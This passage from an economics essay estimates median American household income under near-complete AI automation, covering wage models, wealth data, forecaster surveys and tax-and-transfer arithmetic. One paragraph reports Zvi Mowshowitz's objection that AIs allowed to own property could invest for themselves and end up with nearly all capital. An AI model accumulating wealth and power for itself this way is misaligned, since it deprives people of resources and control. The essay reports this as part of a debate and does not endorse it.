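A worker earns more than a unit of capital only while workers are scarce in the tasks machines can't do. If machines can do 97 percent of tasks, workers are scarce only when there are more than 32 units of capital per worker (0.97/0.03). With less capital, there are too many workers for the last 3 percent of tasks, so some have to compete with machines on the others, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. In one illustration with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until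 machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 percent.

More investment can prevent or reverse the collapse. The outcome therefore depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation, as their four scenarios show.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise, while output grows 2% a year |
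| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. The parameters imply a final wage about 64 percent below the starting one. That number deserves little confidence, because Trammell shows that an equally reasonable setup for the calculation could give almost any wage, and reports that Korinek confirmed there was no particular justification for the setup used. The timing is more informative, because it shows that people can lose the higher wages they earn from being scarce while some tasks still require them.

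The bout-of-automation scenario is most relevant if machines come to do 97 percent of the work and automation then stalls. In that scenario, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines to make people scarce again. But wages don't recover if the economy also depends on a resource in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add to the business-as-usual scenario a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, people are no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks always remain for them.

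Later models cover the range between these outcomes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds two thresholds for the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. Labour's share of income falls once the elasticity exceeds 1, but wages fall only above a second, higher value that lies outside the range of estimates based on past machines. Between the two thresholds, workers get a smaller share but higher pay. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens as the share of work that requires people approaches zero. Labour income can survive then only if the economy grows fast enough to make up for the shrinking share.

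### Whether labour's share would reach zero

Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing. In Korinek and Suh's model, investors keep building machines because, with the chosen parameters, a machine produces output worth half its cost every year once automation is complete. Albrecht doubts that investment would stay so profitable, and argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or capital accumulates without end.

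Albrecht is wrong that perfect substitution alone would make labour worthless. The boat builders in the third row of the table are perfect substitutes for machines, and they still earn a quarter of a boat a day. If a robot is 1 percent cheaper than a worker, the worker has to accept 1 percent less pay. With perfect substitution, labour's share goes to zero only if machines keep multiplying, so both of Albrecht's routes to a zero share depend on endless accumulation.

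Investors will keep adding machines only if each new one earns enough to cover depreciation and the return they want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. AI hardware wears out slowly but becomes obsolete quickly, and Albrecht thinks it could lose 30 percent of its value in a year. A machine would then have to earn about 33 percent of its price annually. If the return on one more machine fell below that, investors would stop adding machines, perhaps with capital receiving 50 to 70 percent of income. Faster progress in AI makes machines more useful, but it also makes existing ones obsolete sooner.

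Obsolescence may be a weaker limit than this suggests. If a chip loses value because new chips do the same work for 30 percent less, a company with a constant budget can buy more computing every year. Spending on machines could level off while the work they can do keeps growing. Scarce land or energy would be a firmer limit, as Albrecht recognises.

If capital's share stopped at 70 percent, workers as a group could do well. For example, if output tripled while labour's share fell from 60 to 30 percent, total wages would rise by half. But pay may still be low even if capital stops accumulating. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, investors eventually stop adding machines, and labour keeps a share above zero. By then there are so many machines for each unit of the resource that one more worker, like one more machine, adds very little output.

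## Who would own the machines and receive their income

Income that no longer went to workers would go to the owners of machines, companies and land. Without redistribution, the median household's share would depend on who owned these assets when automation arrived, and on whether people could live on the income from a small stake.

### What Americans own now

Every three years the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks families what they own and owe. The latest results are in its *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). A family's net worth is everything it owns minus its debts. According to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*, the median was $215,900 in 2025, only 2 percent more than in 2022 after inflation. In the poorest quarter of families, the median fell from $3,800 to $1,700.

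The richest 1 percent held about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 31.7 percent of all household wealth, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*. That implies total wealth of about $174 trillion, or an average of roughly $1.3 million for each of some 134 million households. This average is about six times the overall median.

The Federal Reserve also estimates each group's share of wealth every quarter. It fills in the quarters between surveys and projects forward from the latest one, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The table gives shares for the second quarter of 2026. The wealth shares come from Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). The stock shares combine figures from Market Realist's *Felix Nikolas Prehn* and Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026).

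| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of wealth | Share of stocks and funds outside retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% |

The median household is at the very top of the poorest half. The average within that half is only about $60,000.

Families in the middle of the wealth distribution hold most of their wealth in housing. Money Talks News' *Americans 75 and Older Saw Their Net Worth Jump 37%* reports that the median homeowner had $230,000 in home equity in 2025. That is more than the median family's entire net worth. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* that only 19 percent of families owned shares directly, with a typical holding of $30,000. More families, 54.9 percent, had retirement accounts, with a median balance of $106,000, according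 to Money Talks News. But because 45 percent of families had none, the family with median retirement savings would rank in the bottom tenth of account holders.

Some of this inequality reflects age. Median net worth was $33,000 for families headed by someone under 35 and $504,000 for those headed by someone 75 or older, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Young families today can expect to save from their pay for decades, but if that pay collapsed, they would be left with roughly what they already had.

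### How unequal ownership is

Trammell and Patel describe inequality with the Gini coefficient. To calculate it, take the difference in income or wealth between two households and average it over all possible pairs:

**Gini coefficient = average difference between two households / (2 × average per household)**

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every household has the same amount and close to 1 if one household has everything. If a quarter of households owned everything in equal shares and the rest owned nothing, the Gini would be 0.75. If a tenth did, it would be 0.9.

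The essay puts the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The income figure looks too low, because the Congressional Budget Office's averages for 2021 imply at least 0.46 for market income, even on the most equal assumptions about the second and fourth fifths.

For wealth, 0.75 is about the lowest value that the shares in the table allow. It is calculated as if all households within each group were equally rich, but the richest 0.1 percent alone hold 15 percent of all wealth. The true figure is probably around 0.8, so the 0.83 that Trammell originally cited from a report by the bank UBS may have been closer. Trammell replaced it after the report went offline, suspecting an error.

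The stock estimate starts from 2023 data, in which the richest 1 percent owned 54 percent of stocks and the next 9 percent owned 39 percent. Those shares give a Gini of 0.90, and the 2026 shares give 0.88. Averaging the holdings within a group can only lower the Gini, so Trammell and Patel's calculation gives a minimum, although they say it does not. A more serious problem is that the 2026 shares leave out retirement accounts, and the 2023 shares probably do too. Including them would show wider ownership, though 42 percent of Americans had no stocks of any kind in 2022.

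Trammell and Patel also write that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth. The Federal Reserve's survey suggests that fewer than one family in eight is in that position, since the median wealth of the poorest quarter is $1,700. But that amount would make little difference to someone who had to live on their assets.

### Why saving used to raise wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can replace workers.

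Suppose ten carpenters share five hammers. Five more hammers would be very useful, but any beyond that would add little because no carpenter would be free to use them. If rich people keep saving and buying hammers, each hammer earns less, and the carpenters' pay rises because employers are short of carpenters. The savers' total income can even fall. Trammell and Patel compare the savers to the owners of a few oases in a desert, who earn a lot by selling water. If the owners all dig new wells until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks, and the people who drink the water benefit instead.

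Several facts fit this account. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which makes sense if labour is what firms are short of. Piketty's evidence to the contrary comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was scarcer than before or since but its share of income dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite work by Matthew Rognlie in which the anomaly disappears after corrections for housing, depreciation and prices.

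The correction depends on machines needing people. In the previous section's boat-building economy, once machines could do all the work, a roughly tenfold increase in compute raised the owners' income from 975 to 9,975 boats a day and left wages unchanged. The owners' saving also didn't reduce the income from each machine.

If capital received all income and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Income inequality would rise only part of the way to that level if capital's share stopped at 60 or 70 percent, as Albrecht thinks possible.

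### Houses and private companies

Households hold different mixes of assets, which makes things worse for the middle. According to Trammell and Patel, real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Quadrillionaires might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but they would have no use for a million family homes around Kansas City.

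Land might become valuable if solar panels and robot factories covered much of the country, but a typical house comes with little of it. The median American house cost $411,000 when the essay appeared, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of what a buyer pays for is the building, which wears out, and in cities also the location near other people. Being close to an office would be worth much less if nobody worked there.

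Shares in companies should do better, since companies would own the machines. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a broad index fund to rise, although share prices might fall. An owner would then gain by keeping the fund and collecting the dividends, but could lose money if forced to sell.

The largest gains may go to firms whose shares the public can't buy. When the essay appeared in December 2025, the sultan of Oman could invest in the AI company xAI, but Americans could not do so directly through a workplace retirement account. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, and explaining it publicly would help competitors. Large investors can do their own research, so they will pay more for the shares.

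Ordinary savers have some access to private AI companies through public companies that own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. But if wealth became very concentrated, companies would have less reason to go public, since small investors would have little money to offer. The owners of AI companies also may not capture most of the gains, just as railways enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built them.

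### How the gaps would widen

Even if everyone started with the same assets, differences in saving would gradually make their wealth unequal. Suppose two families have $1 million each and capital earns 20 percent a year. One family spends a tenth of its return and the other spends half, so their fortunes grow by 18 percent and 10 percent a year. After 30 years the first family has about $143 million and the second has about $17 million.

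Trammell and Patel think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 with equal tax rates, saving and returns, and no sudden losses of wealth. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. However, rich people have historically saved more than others, and they may also earn higher returns because some investments are worth making only on a large scale. Between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

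At present, new entrepreneurs get rich and displace old fortunes. That would stop if machines did the work of entrepreneurs, because the profits would go to whoever already owned the machines. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel do see some ways AI could help small investors, for instance by making private companies easier to value or pooling many people's savings cheaply.

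Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that their conclusion follows almost arithmetically from their premises, but that several premises are unstated and doubtful. These include the assumptions that humans survive, continue to own most capital and can invest sensibly when machines are far more intelligent than they are. Mowshowitz also doubts that property claims would hold in such a world.

The ownership premise matters most. If the law let AIs own property, Mowshowitz expects they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar objection. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay adds that new kinds of assets might appear too quickly for index funds to include them, and that AIs would know about them first. Trammell and Patel expect people who spend the same amount on investment advice to get the same AI advice. This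 would help people compete with one another but not with AIs that invested for themselves.

### Whether a small holding could make its owner rich

Extreme inequality does not by itself make the median household poor. In the example of the two savers, the family that fell far behind still became 17 times richer. Mowshowitz would happily accept other people owning galaxies, so long as everyone had plenty and could enjoy it in peace. Patel thinks inequality on that scale would be hard to justify even if everyone had an income of $10 million a year. The economist Tom Holden, whose objection Mowshowitz reports, argues that what matters is inequality in consumption rather than wealth. An owner who reinvests everything consumes nothing extra, though Mowshowitz grants that great wealth tends to become political power.

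For median income the absolute amount is what counts, and it depends on what a household owns at the start.

A household with no assets gains nothing from a high return on capital. If $1,700 grew a hundredfold, the resulting $170,000 would yield $8,500 a year at 5 percent. But most of that $1,700 may be a car or a bank balance needed for next month's rent, leaving little or nothing to invest. Cheaper goods would help only if the household had some money to spend. Mowshowitz expects such people to depend on government transfers or private charity, and to die if they receive neither. Supporting them would cost little compared with total wealth, so the difficulty is whether anyone with the power to pay would choose to. Children born after the transition would be in the same position unless they inherited something.

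A household whose only asset is its house has somewhere to live but still needs money for food, repairs, property tax and any remaining mortgage payments. It could sell the house and invest the proceeds, but then it would have to pay rent. If millions of households that had lost their wages tried to sell at once, house prices would fall.

The house could become a good asset if land became very scarce. If an acre rented for $1 million a year, as in the earlier solar-panel example, a fifth of an acre would rent for $200,000. The owner would have to move somewhere cheaper to collect that rent, but would be much better off than a tenant. This may be a long way off, since Trammell and Patel put the share of global income that now goes to natural resources at only about 5 percent.

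How far a household's retirement account could replace its wages depends heavily on when those wages stop. At a 5 percent return, the median balance of $106,000 provides $5,300 a year. It would have to grow more than 16-fold to provide $87,000 a year, which would take about 13 years at 25 percent annual growth after inflation, with no withdrawals.

But a household without wages has to live off the account. Suppose it withdraws $50,000 at the start of each year and the remainder still grows by 25 percent. The $106,000 runs out in the third year. An account of $250,000 lasts forever, because growth exactly replaces each withdrawal. An account of $300,000 reaches about $4.6 million after 20 years.

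Households with similar savings could therefore end up with very different wealth if they began on opposite sides of that threshold. Government transfers would lower the threshold. If they covered $30,000 of the household's spending, it would need to withdraw only $20,000 a year, and $100,000 would be enough. The median account would then be just large enough to last. The results also depend on a return of 25 percent from the first year, when share prices might be falling.

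Relative wealth also matters for buying things that machines can't make more of, such as land. Suppose a household's shares become ten times more valuable while the economy grows a thousandfold and land keeps the same share of income. The household can buy many more manufactured goods than before, but only about a hundredth as much land. It might be unable to afford a home in its own city, even with excellent medical care and robots to do the housework.

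### A model in which the average rises and the poor lose

In these examples, people lose all their pay. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a less extreme case, partial automation, in which some households can end up poorer even while the economy grows. Households are either low-skilled or high-skilled, and move between the two groups at random. They save because they can't buy insurance against a drop in pay (the "incomplete markets" of the title). Their savings earn a return on capital, which includes a share of the net profits from automation. Firms choose how much to automate. Automation makes the economy more productive and raises the pay of high-skilled people, but it takes over paid tasks from low-skilled people.

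Bayraktar compares the economy's long-run state without automation to its long-run state when firms automate as much as they like. In the more optimistic of two main scenarios, output rises by 44 percent and the stock of capital by 63 percent. The results for households are less even:

| Optimistic scenario | No automation | Firms automate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 | +18% |
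| Pay, low-skilled | 0.671 | 0.496 | −26% |
| Pay, high-skilled | 1.119 | 2.115 | +89% |
| Consumption, low-skilled with little wealth | 0.844 | 0.702 | −17% |
| Consumption, high-skilled with little wealth | 1.051 | 1.129 | +7% |

Low-skilled households with little wealth are 18 percent of the population without automation and 16 percent with it. They lose from automation because they live mainly on their pay and own too little capital to benefit from the growth. Low-skilled households with a lot of capital have some protection.

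In the pessimistic scenario, automation wears out existing equipment faster and makes it harder for low-skilled people to move up, and total consumption falls by half. That result depends heavily on assumptions nobody has measured. If AI instead helped people move into skilled work, consumption at the same level of automation would be 1.162 instead of 0.609, almost as high as without automation. Bayraktar places the present American economy near the boundary between the two scenarios, slightly on the pessimistic side, but assumes rather than estimates the effects on pay in that calculation.

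In the pessimistic scenario of the model, Bayraktar varies the share of automation profits that goes to American households rather than to foreigners and other claimants. Raising that share from zero to 60 percent increases total consumption by only about 1.5 percent. The profits go to households in proportion to the capital they already hold, so those with little capital receive almost none. American ownership of the machines would therefore do little for the median household unless that household was among the owners.

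## Projections of the median income

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of median American income in an economy where machines do 97 percent of the work. Forecasters and economists have studied less extreme scenarios, in which most people keep their jobs. Their results show what experts expect from capable AI, but a figure for near-complete automation has to be calculated from output, ownership and transfers.

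### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

The closest thing to a conditional forecast comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell (2026). They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took respondents about eight hours on average.

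Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. With rapid progress, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, adds that AI in the rapid scenario performs like a highly competent chief executive and that robots can do every task in an autonomous factory.

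Participants then forecast the economy under each description. These are the economists' median answers for 2050:

| | Latest figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of output | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Real median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

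(The latest income figure is for 2023 and the others are for 2025.) With rapid progress, the economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth in 2050, up from 71.2 percent in 2023.

An income of $100,000 would be 24 percent above the 2023 median, a gain of 0.8 percent a year. Real median household income grew by about 0.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. The economists therefore expected AI that beats people at most tasks to raise a typical household's income about as fast as ordinary progress has. With rapid progress, output in 2050 would be 25 percent higher than in their unconditional forecast, but median income would be only 7 percent higher. The AI experts expected faster economic growth, at 5.3 percent a year, but a lower median income of $95,000. They also expected the labour share to fall further, reaching 40 percent.

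These numbers are for an economy still far from 97 percent automation. The economists expected 6 percent unemployment, so about 52 percent of adults would still have jobs. If automation had cut paid hours by 97 percent, the remaining work would provide full-time jobs for about 2 percent of adults.

The gap between what AI can do and how many people still work comes mostly from slow adoption. Many economists wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity, and some mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues had also reminded participants that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. So the $100,000 is mainly a forecast for a country in which machines could do most of the work but firms still employ people to do much of it, and it is of little use for predicting incomes after firms stop doing so.

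Karger and colleagues found that the economists' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If progress is rapid, their pooled answers give roughly a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but they answered before most of the AI advances of 2026 and might choose a higher number now.

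### Scenarios in which most people still work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, considers larger changes over a shorter period. It compares modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

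Pay in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, ends up 11.5 percent lower than without AI. In all other occupations it is 34 percent higher, because AI can't do that work and the rest of the economy needs more of it. If both partners kept their jobs, an accountant and an electrician who had earned equal pay would together gain about 11 percent, while a couple who were both accountants would lose 11.5 percent.

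This pattern depends on plenty of work remaining for people. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their projections stop at 2030. If machines also did the electricians' work, displaced accountants would have far fewer places to go, and the electricians might lose their raise. The model also can't produce a median household income, because it assumes the same wage for everyone in a group of occupations and leaves out people's decisions about how much to save.

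Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario, in which output is 8 percent higher by 2030 and cognitive employment is 4 percent lower.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario that is much worse for the median household. Output after 30 years is 35 percent higher than it would have been without the additional effects of AI, and all of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. People who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned anyway, though they get somewhat better government services, and people who lose their jobs presumably become poorer. The median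 household therefore gains almost nothing. Dynan and colleagues assume this split to study its effect on the federal budget, so it isn't a finding. They also assume that only 6 percent of workers are displaced.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) is the study closest in subject to near-complete automation. It simulates many individual households as machines take over more tasks. The households earn different returns on their wealth, and the differences persist from year to year. Every payment in the model has a recipient, so money can't appear from nowhere. Wossnig ran each experiment 10 to 12 times with different random numbers.

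Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it close to 0.63. The basic income can still help people in the middle by raising their incomes, but if they spend the money each year, their wealth doesn't rise and the improvement doesn't show up in the Gini coefficient for wealth.

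Wossnig uses the simulation to compare policies, not to make point forecasts, so it gives no median income in dollars. The simulated country also starts out more equal than the United States, with the richest tenth of households owning about 53 percent of wealth, compared with nearly 69 percent in the Federal Reserve's figures. Wossnig assumes that profits from owning AI technology stay at about an eighth of output, but calls this conservative and thinks they could rise to a quarter, or in an extreme case almost half. Because the United States owns the technology, those profits stay in the country, and the median depends on which households receive them.

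### Metaculus forecasts for 2035

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from people who forecast on the Metaculus website. On 5 December 2026 it showed these forecasts for 2035:

| Outcome in 2035 | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources of the median family, as a multiple of the poverty threshold | 2.5 | 2.14 to 2.97 | 34 |
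| The same for a family at the 20th percentile | 1.23 | 0.98 to 1.57 | 33 |
| Median hourly wage, change since 2025 | +3% | −4% to +11% | 38 |
| Output per hour worked, change since 2025 | +28% | +18% to +40% | 42 |
| Labour share | 55.7% | 51.0% to 60.3% | 50 |
| Employment, change since 2025 | −2% | −11% to +5% | 61 |
| Average weekly hours | 36.5 | 31.6 to 38.8 | 47 |

Forecasters expect the median family's resources to be 2.44 times the poverty threshold in 2030 and to barely change by 2035. They expect an hour of work to produce over a quarter more than in 2025, but the median wage to rise by only 3 percent. The forecast fall in the labour share is too small to explain this gap, so much of the gain presumably goes to better-paid workers.

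These forecasts are even further from 97 percent automation than the economists' survey, since employment falls by only about 2 percent. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes some conditional questions, which assume either no AI progress or strong economic growth. If AI stops improving on benchmarks, forecasters expect employment in 2035 to be 0.7 percent higher than in 2025 instead of 2 percent lower. None of the hub's questions covers incomes after near-complete automation.

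Other prediction sites offer little more. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what % of people will be living in extreme poverty* is one of the few questions that assume AGI, but it covers the whole world, and its median forecast of 6.8 percent comes from 16 forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the real median household income in the United States* (2020) was about income in 2030 and was not conditional on AI. The site annulled it after 26 people had made forecasts.

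Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will the US economy still be "normal"* give an 11 percent chance that median household income will have fallen by more than 40 percent relative to the average by February 2029. That is surprisingly high for such a collapse within about two years, but the traders lose no real money if they are wrong, and they gave several other economic upheavals about the same chance.

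### How far the labour share can fall

The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, proposes a simple way to judge whether workers as a group would lose. Total labour income is output multiplied by the labour share. If labour would have received 60 percent of output without AI, the share at which workers break even is:

**break-even labour share = 60% × (output without AI / output with AI)**

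Suppose output per person would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI but grows by 5 percent with it. After ten years, output per person is 34 percent higher than it would have been. The labour share can then fall to about 45 percent without lowering total labour income. With 10 percent growth, the share can fall to 28 percent.

Anthropic's extreme scenario is almost exactly on the break-even line, because 45 percent of 1.32 is about 0.60. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as support for the view that labour income need not fall when the labour share does.

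If people's share of income fell to 3 percent, output would have to be 20 times its no-AI level for them to break even. That would take about 40 years if AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent, or about 12 years if it raised growth to 30 percent. If the labour share fell to 3 percent sooner, workers would need transfers to make up the difference. Applying the rule to a fall within ten years gives:

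| Annual growth with AI | Output relative to no AI | Break-even labour share | Transfer needed if the share is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 45% | 42% of output |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 28% | 25% of output |
| 30% | 11 times | 5% | 2% of output |

Tabarrok concludes that rapid growth would make the redistribution problem surprisingly small. In the most dramatic of three cases, the labour share drops to 22.9 percent, output grows by 10 percent a year, and a transfer of 5.3 percent of output is enough to compensate workers. But with the same growth and a labour share of 3 percent, the transfer would have to be 25 percent of output. Total federal revenue is now about 17 percent of output.

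Tabarrok suggests compensating workers by replacing payroll taxes with a consumption tax, which people who live off capital would also pay. Payroll taxes now raise about 6 percent of output, or a tenth of labour income. But if labour income were 3 percent of output, payroll taxes at the same rate would raise only 0.3 percent of output, so abolishing them could give workers almost nothing.

Even if workers as a group broke even, the median worker might not. If 3 in 100 workers kept their jobs and were paid 33 times as much as before, total labour income would be about the same and the median worker would earn nothing. Tabarrok acknowledges that a stable total can hide large losses. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of output, and Korinek and colleagues say that compensation on this scale for technological change has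 no precedent. Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment could happen as people retire and new workers choose other careers, such as nursing instead of accounting. He admits that this would do little by 2030 but thinks it would matter over ten years. It would help much less if machines could also do the jobs that new workers chose instead.

### Paying every adult $150,000

In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues argue that a tenfold increase in output is a very conservative estimate for full automation. If tax revenue rose in proportion, they calculate, the government could fix Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay all adults an average of more than $150,000 a year. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

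The calculation is easier to check at today's scale. Paying $150,000 from an economy ten times as large is the same burden as paying $15,000 now. There are about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, so the payments would cost about $4 trillion a year today. Federal revenue is about 17 percent of a $30 trillion economy, or $5.1 trillion. The payments would therefore take about four fifths of all federal revenue. (Dynan and colleagues put the cost of a $15,000 basic income at over $5 trillion, but that is for every person, not just every adult.)

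In the larger economy, the fifth of revenue left for everything else the government does would be about $10 trillion, twice what the government now collects in total. It could pay for many of today's other programmes if they grew much more slowly than the economy. It would buy less if doctors, soldiers or land became much more expensive. Retirees might also feel shortchanged. According to Dynan and colleagues, $15,000 is less than two thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit. A retirement benefit that kept pace with tenfold economic growth would therefore exceed $225,000.

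The claim is therefore arithmetically possible, but it assumes that revenue rises in proportion to output. Much of today's revenue comes from taxes on pay, and the government taxes income from capital more lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15 percent of the extra capital income that AI generated for the richest fifth, compared with the average rate of 25.9 percent that group pays on its income now. The 15 percent rate is lower partly because tax rules favour investment in new equipment.

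Suppose owners reinvested 40 percent of the tenfold output and the government taxed only the rest, at 15 percent. It would collect $27 trillion, enough to pay each adult $100,000 if it spent nothing on health care, defence or interest on the debt. To keep revenue at 17 percent of output, it would have to tax the same income at about 28 percent. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government already collects 28 percent of income from existing assets and from unusually high profits, so the rate isn't outlandish, but Congress would still have to raise taxes on new investment well above their present level.

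### The median at 1.3, 10 and 100 times today's output

The same approach gives a rough median income for an economy in which wages have all but disappeared. What follows is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast. It uses today's economy as the no-AI level and these assumptions:

- Output starts at $224,000 per household, which is $30 trillion divided among 134 million households.
- Wages are zero, and all output goes to owners.
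- Owners reinvest 40 percent of output to replace old machines and build new ones, and receive the rest as income.
- The median household receives one eighth of the average income from assets, close to the middle fifth's actual ratio in 2018.
- The government taxes income from assets at 28 percent.
- Transfers to the median household start at $23,000, including health insurance. They either stay there in real terms or rise in proportion to output.

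At today's output, owners would receive $134,400 per household. The median household would receive an eighth of that, $16,800, and keep about $12,100 after tax. This after-tax income would grow in proportion to output.

| Output relative to today | Income from assets after tax | Total if transfers stay at $23,000 | Total if transfers rise with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | $16,000 | $39,000 | $46,000 |
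| 10 times | $121,000 | $144,000 | $351,000 |
| 100 times | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $3.5 million |

For comparison, the middle fifth of households now has about $95,000 after federal taxes and including benefits. (This takes the 2021 figure, removes pandemic relief and adds inflation.)

If output rose by only 30 percent, the median household would lose at least half its income under either rule for transfers. Returning its income to $95,000 would take transfers of about $79,000 per household, or 27 percent of output. Barnett and colleagues would reply that near-complete automation can't happen with so little growth, because an AI workforce that replaced most people could also multiply and produce far more. That may be right in the long run, but if machines were only slightly cheaper than the people they replaced, and firms were slow to build more of them, output could rise slowly at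 first while many people lost their pay.

With ten times today's output, the median household would be richer than now under either rule, and with a hundred times it would have an income of over a million dollars a year. These totals depend heavily on the estimate that the household receives an eighth of the average income from assets, which is probably too high. The estimate is an average for households in the middle of today's income ranking, including some retirees with large portfolios. In addition, much of a typical household's wealth is its home, which wouldn't earn a share of the machines' output.

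The next table varies one assumption at a time and shows how large output would have to be, relative to today, for median household income to return to $95,000.

| Assumption changed | Transfers stay at $23,000 | Transfers rise with output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 2.7 times |
| Tax rate of 15% instead of 28% | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| Owners reinvest 80% instead of 40% | 18 times | 3.5 times |
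| Median household gets 1/40 of the average asset income | 30 times | 3.7 times |
| Median household owns no assets | Never | 4.1 times |

Whether transfers grow with the economy matters more than any other assumption about how income is divided. If they do, the median household's income recovers once output is between 2.5 and 4.1 times today's level, even if the household owns nothing. If they don't, output must reach at least five times today's level, and under some assumptions the median income never recovers. A household with no assets would then receive only $23,000 even in an economy a hundred times as large, and much of that would be health insurance.

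The tax rate matters because it determines whether the government can pay for the transfers. It has little direct effect on the figures in the table because the median household owns so little. Transfers that rose with output would cost about 10 percent of output. A 28 percent tax would raise about 17 percent, leaving less than 7 percent for everything else, while a 15 percent tax would raise only 9 percent, too little to cover the transfers. If owners reinvested 80 percent of output, even the 28 percent tax would raise less than 6 percent, unless the government also taxed reinvested profits. The second column therefore assumes that the government can tax the owners of machines heavily enough to pay for the transfers, and chooses to.

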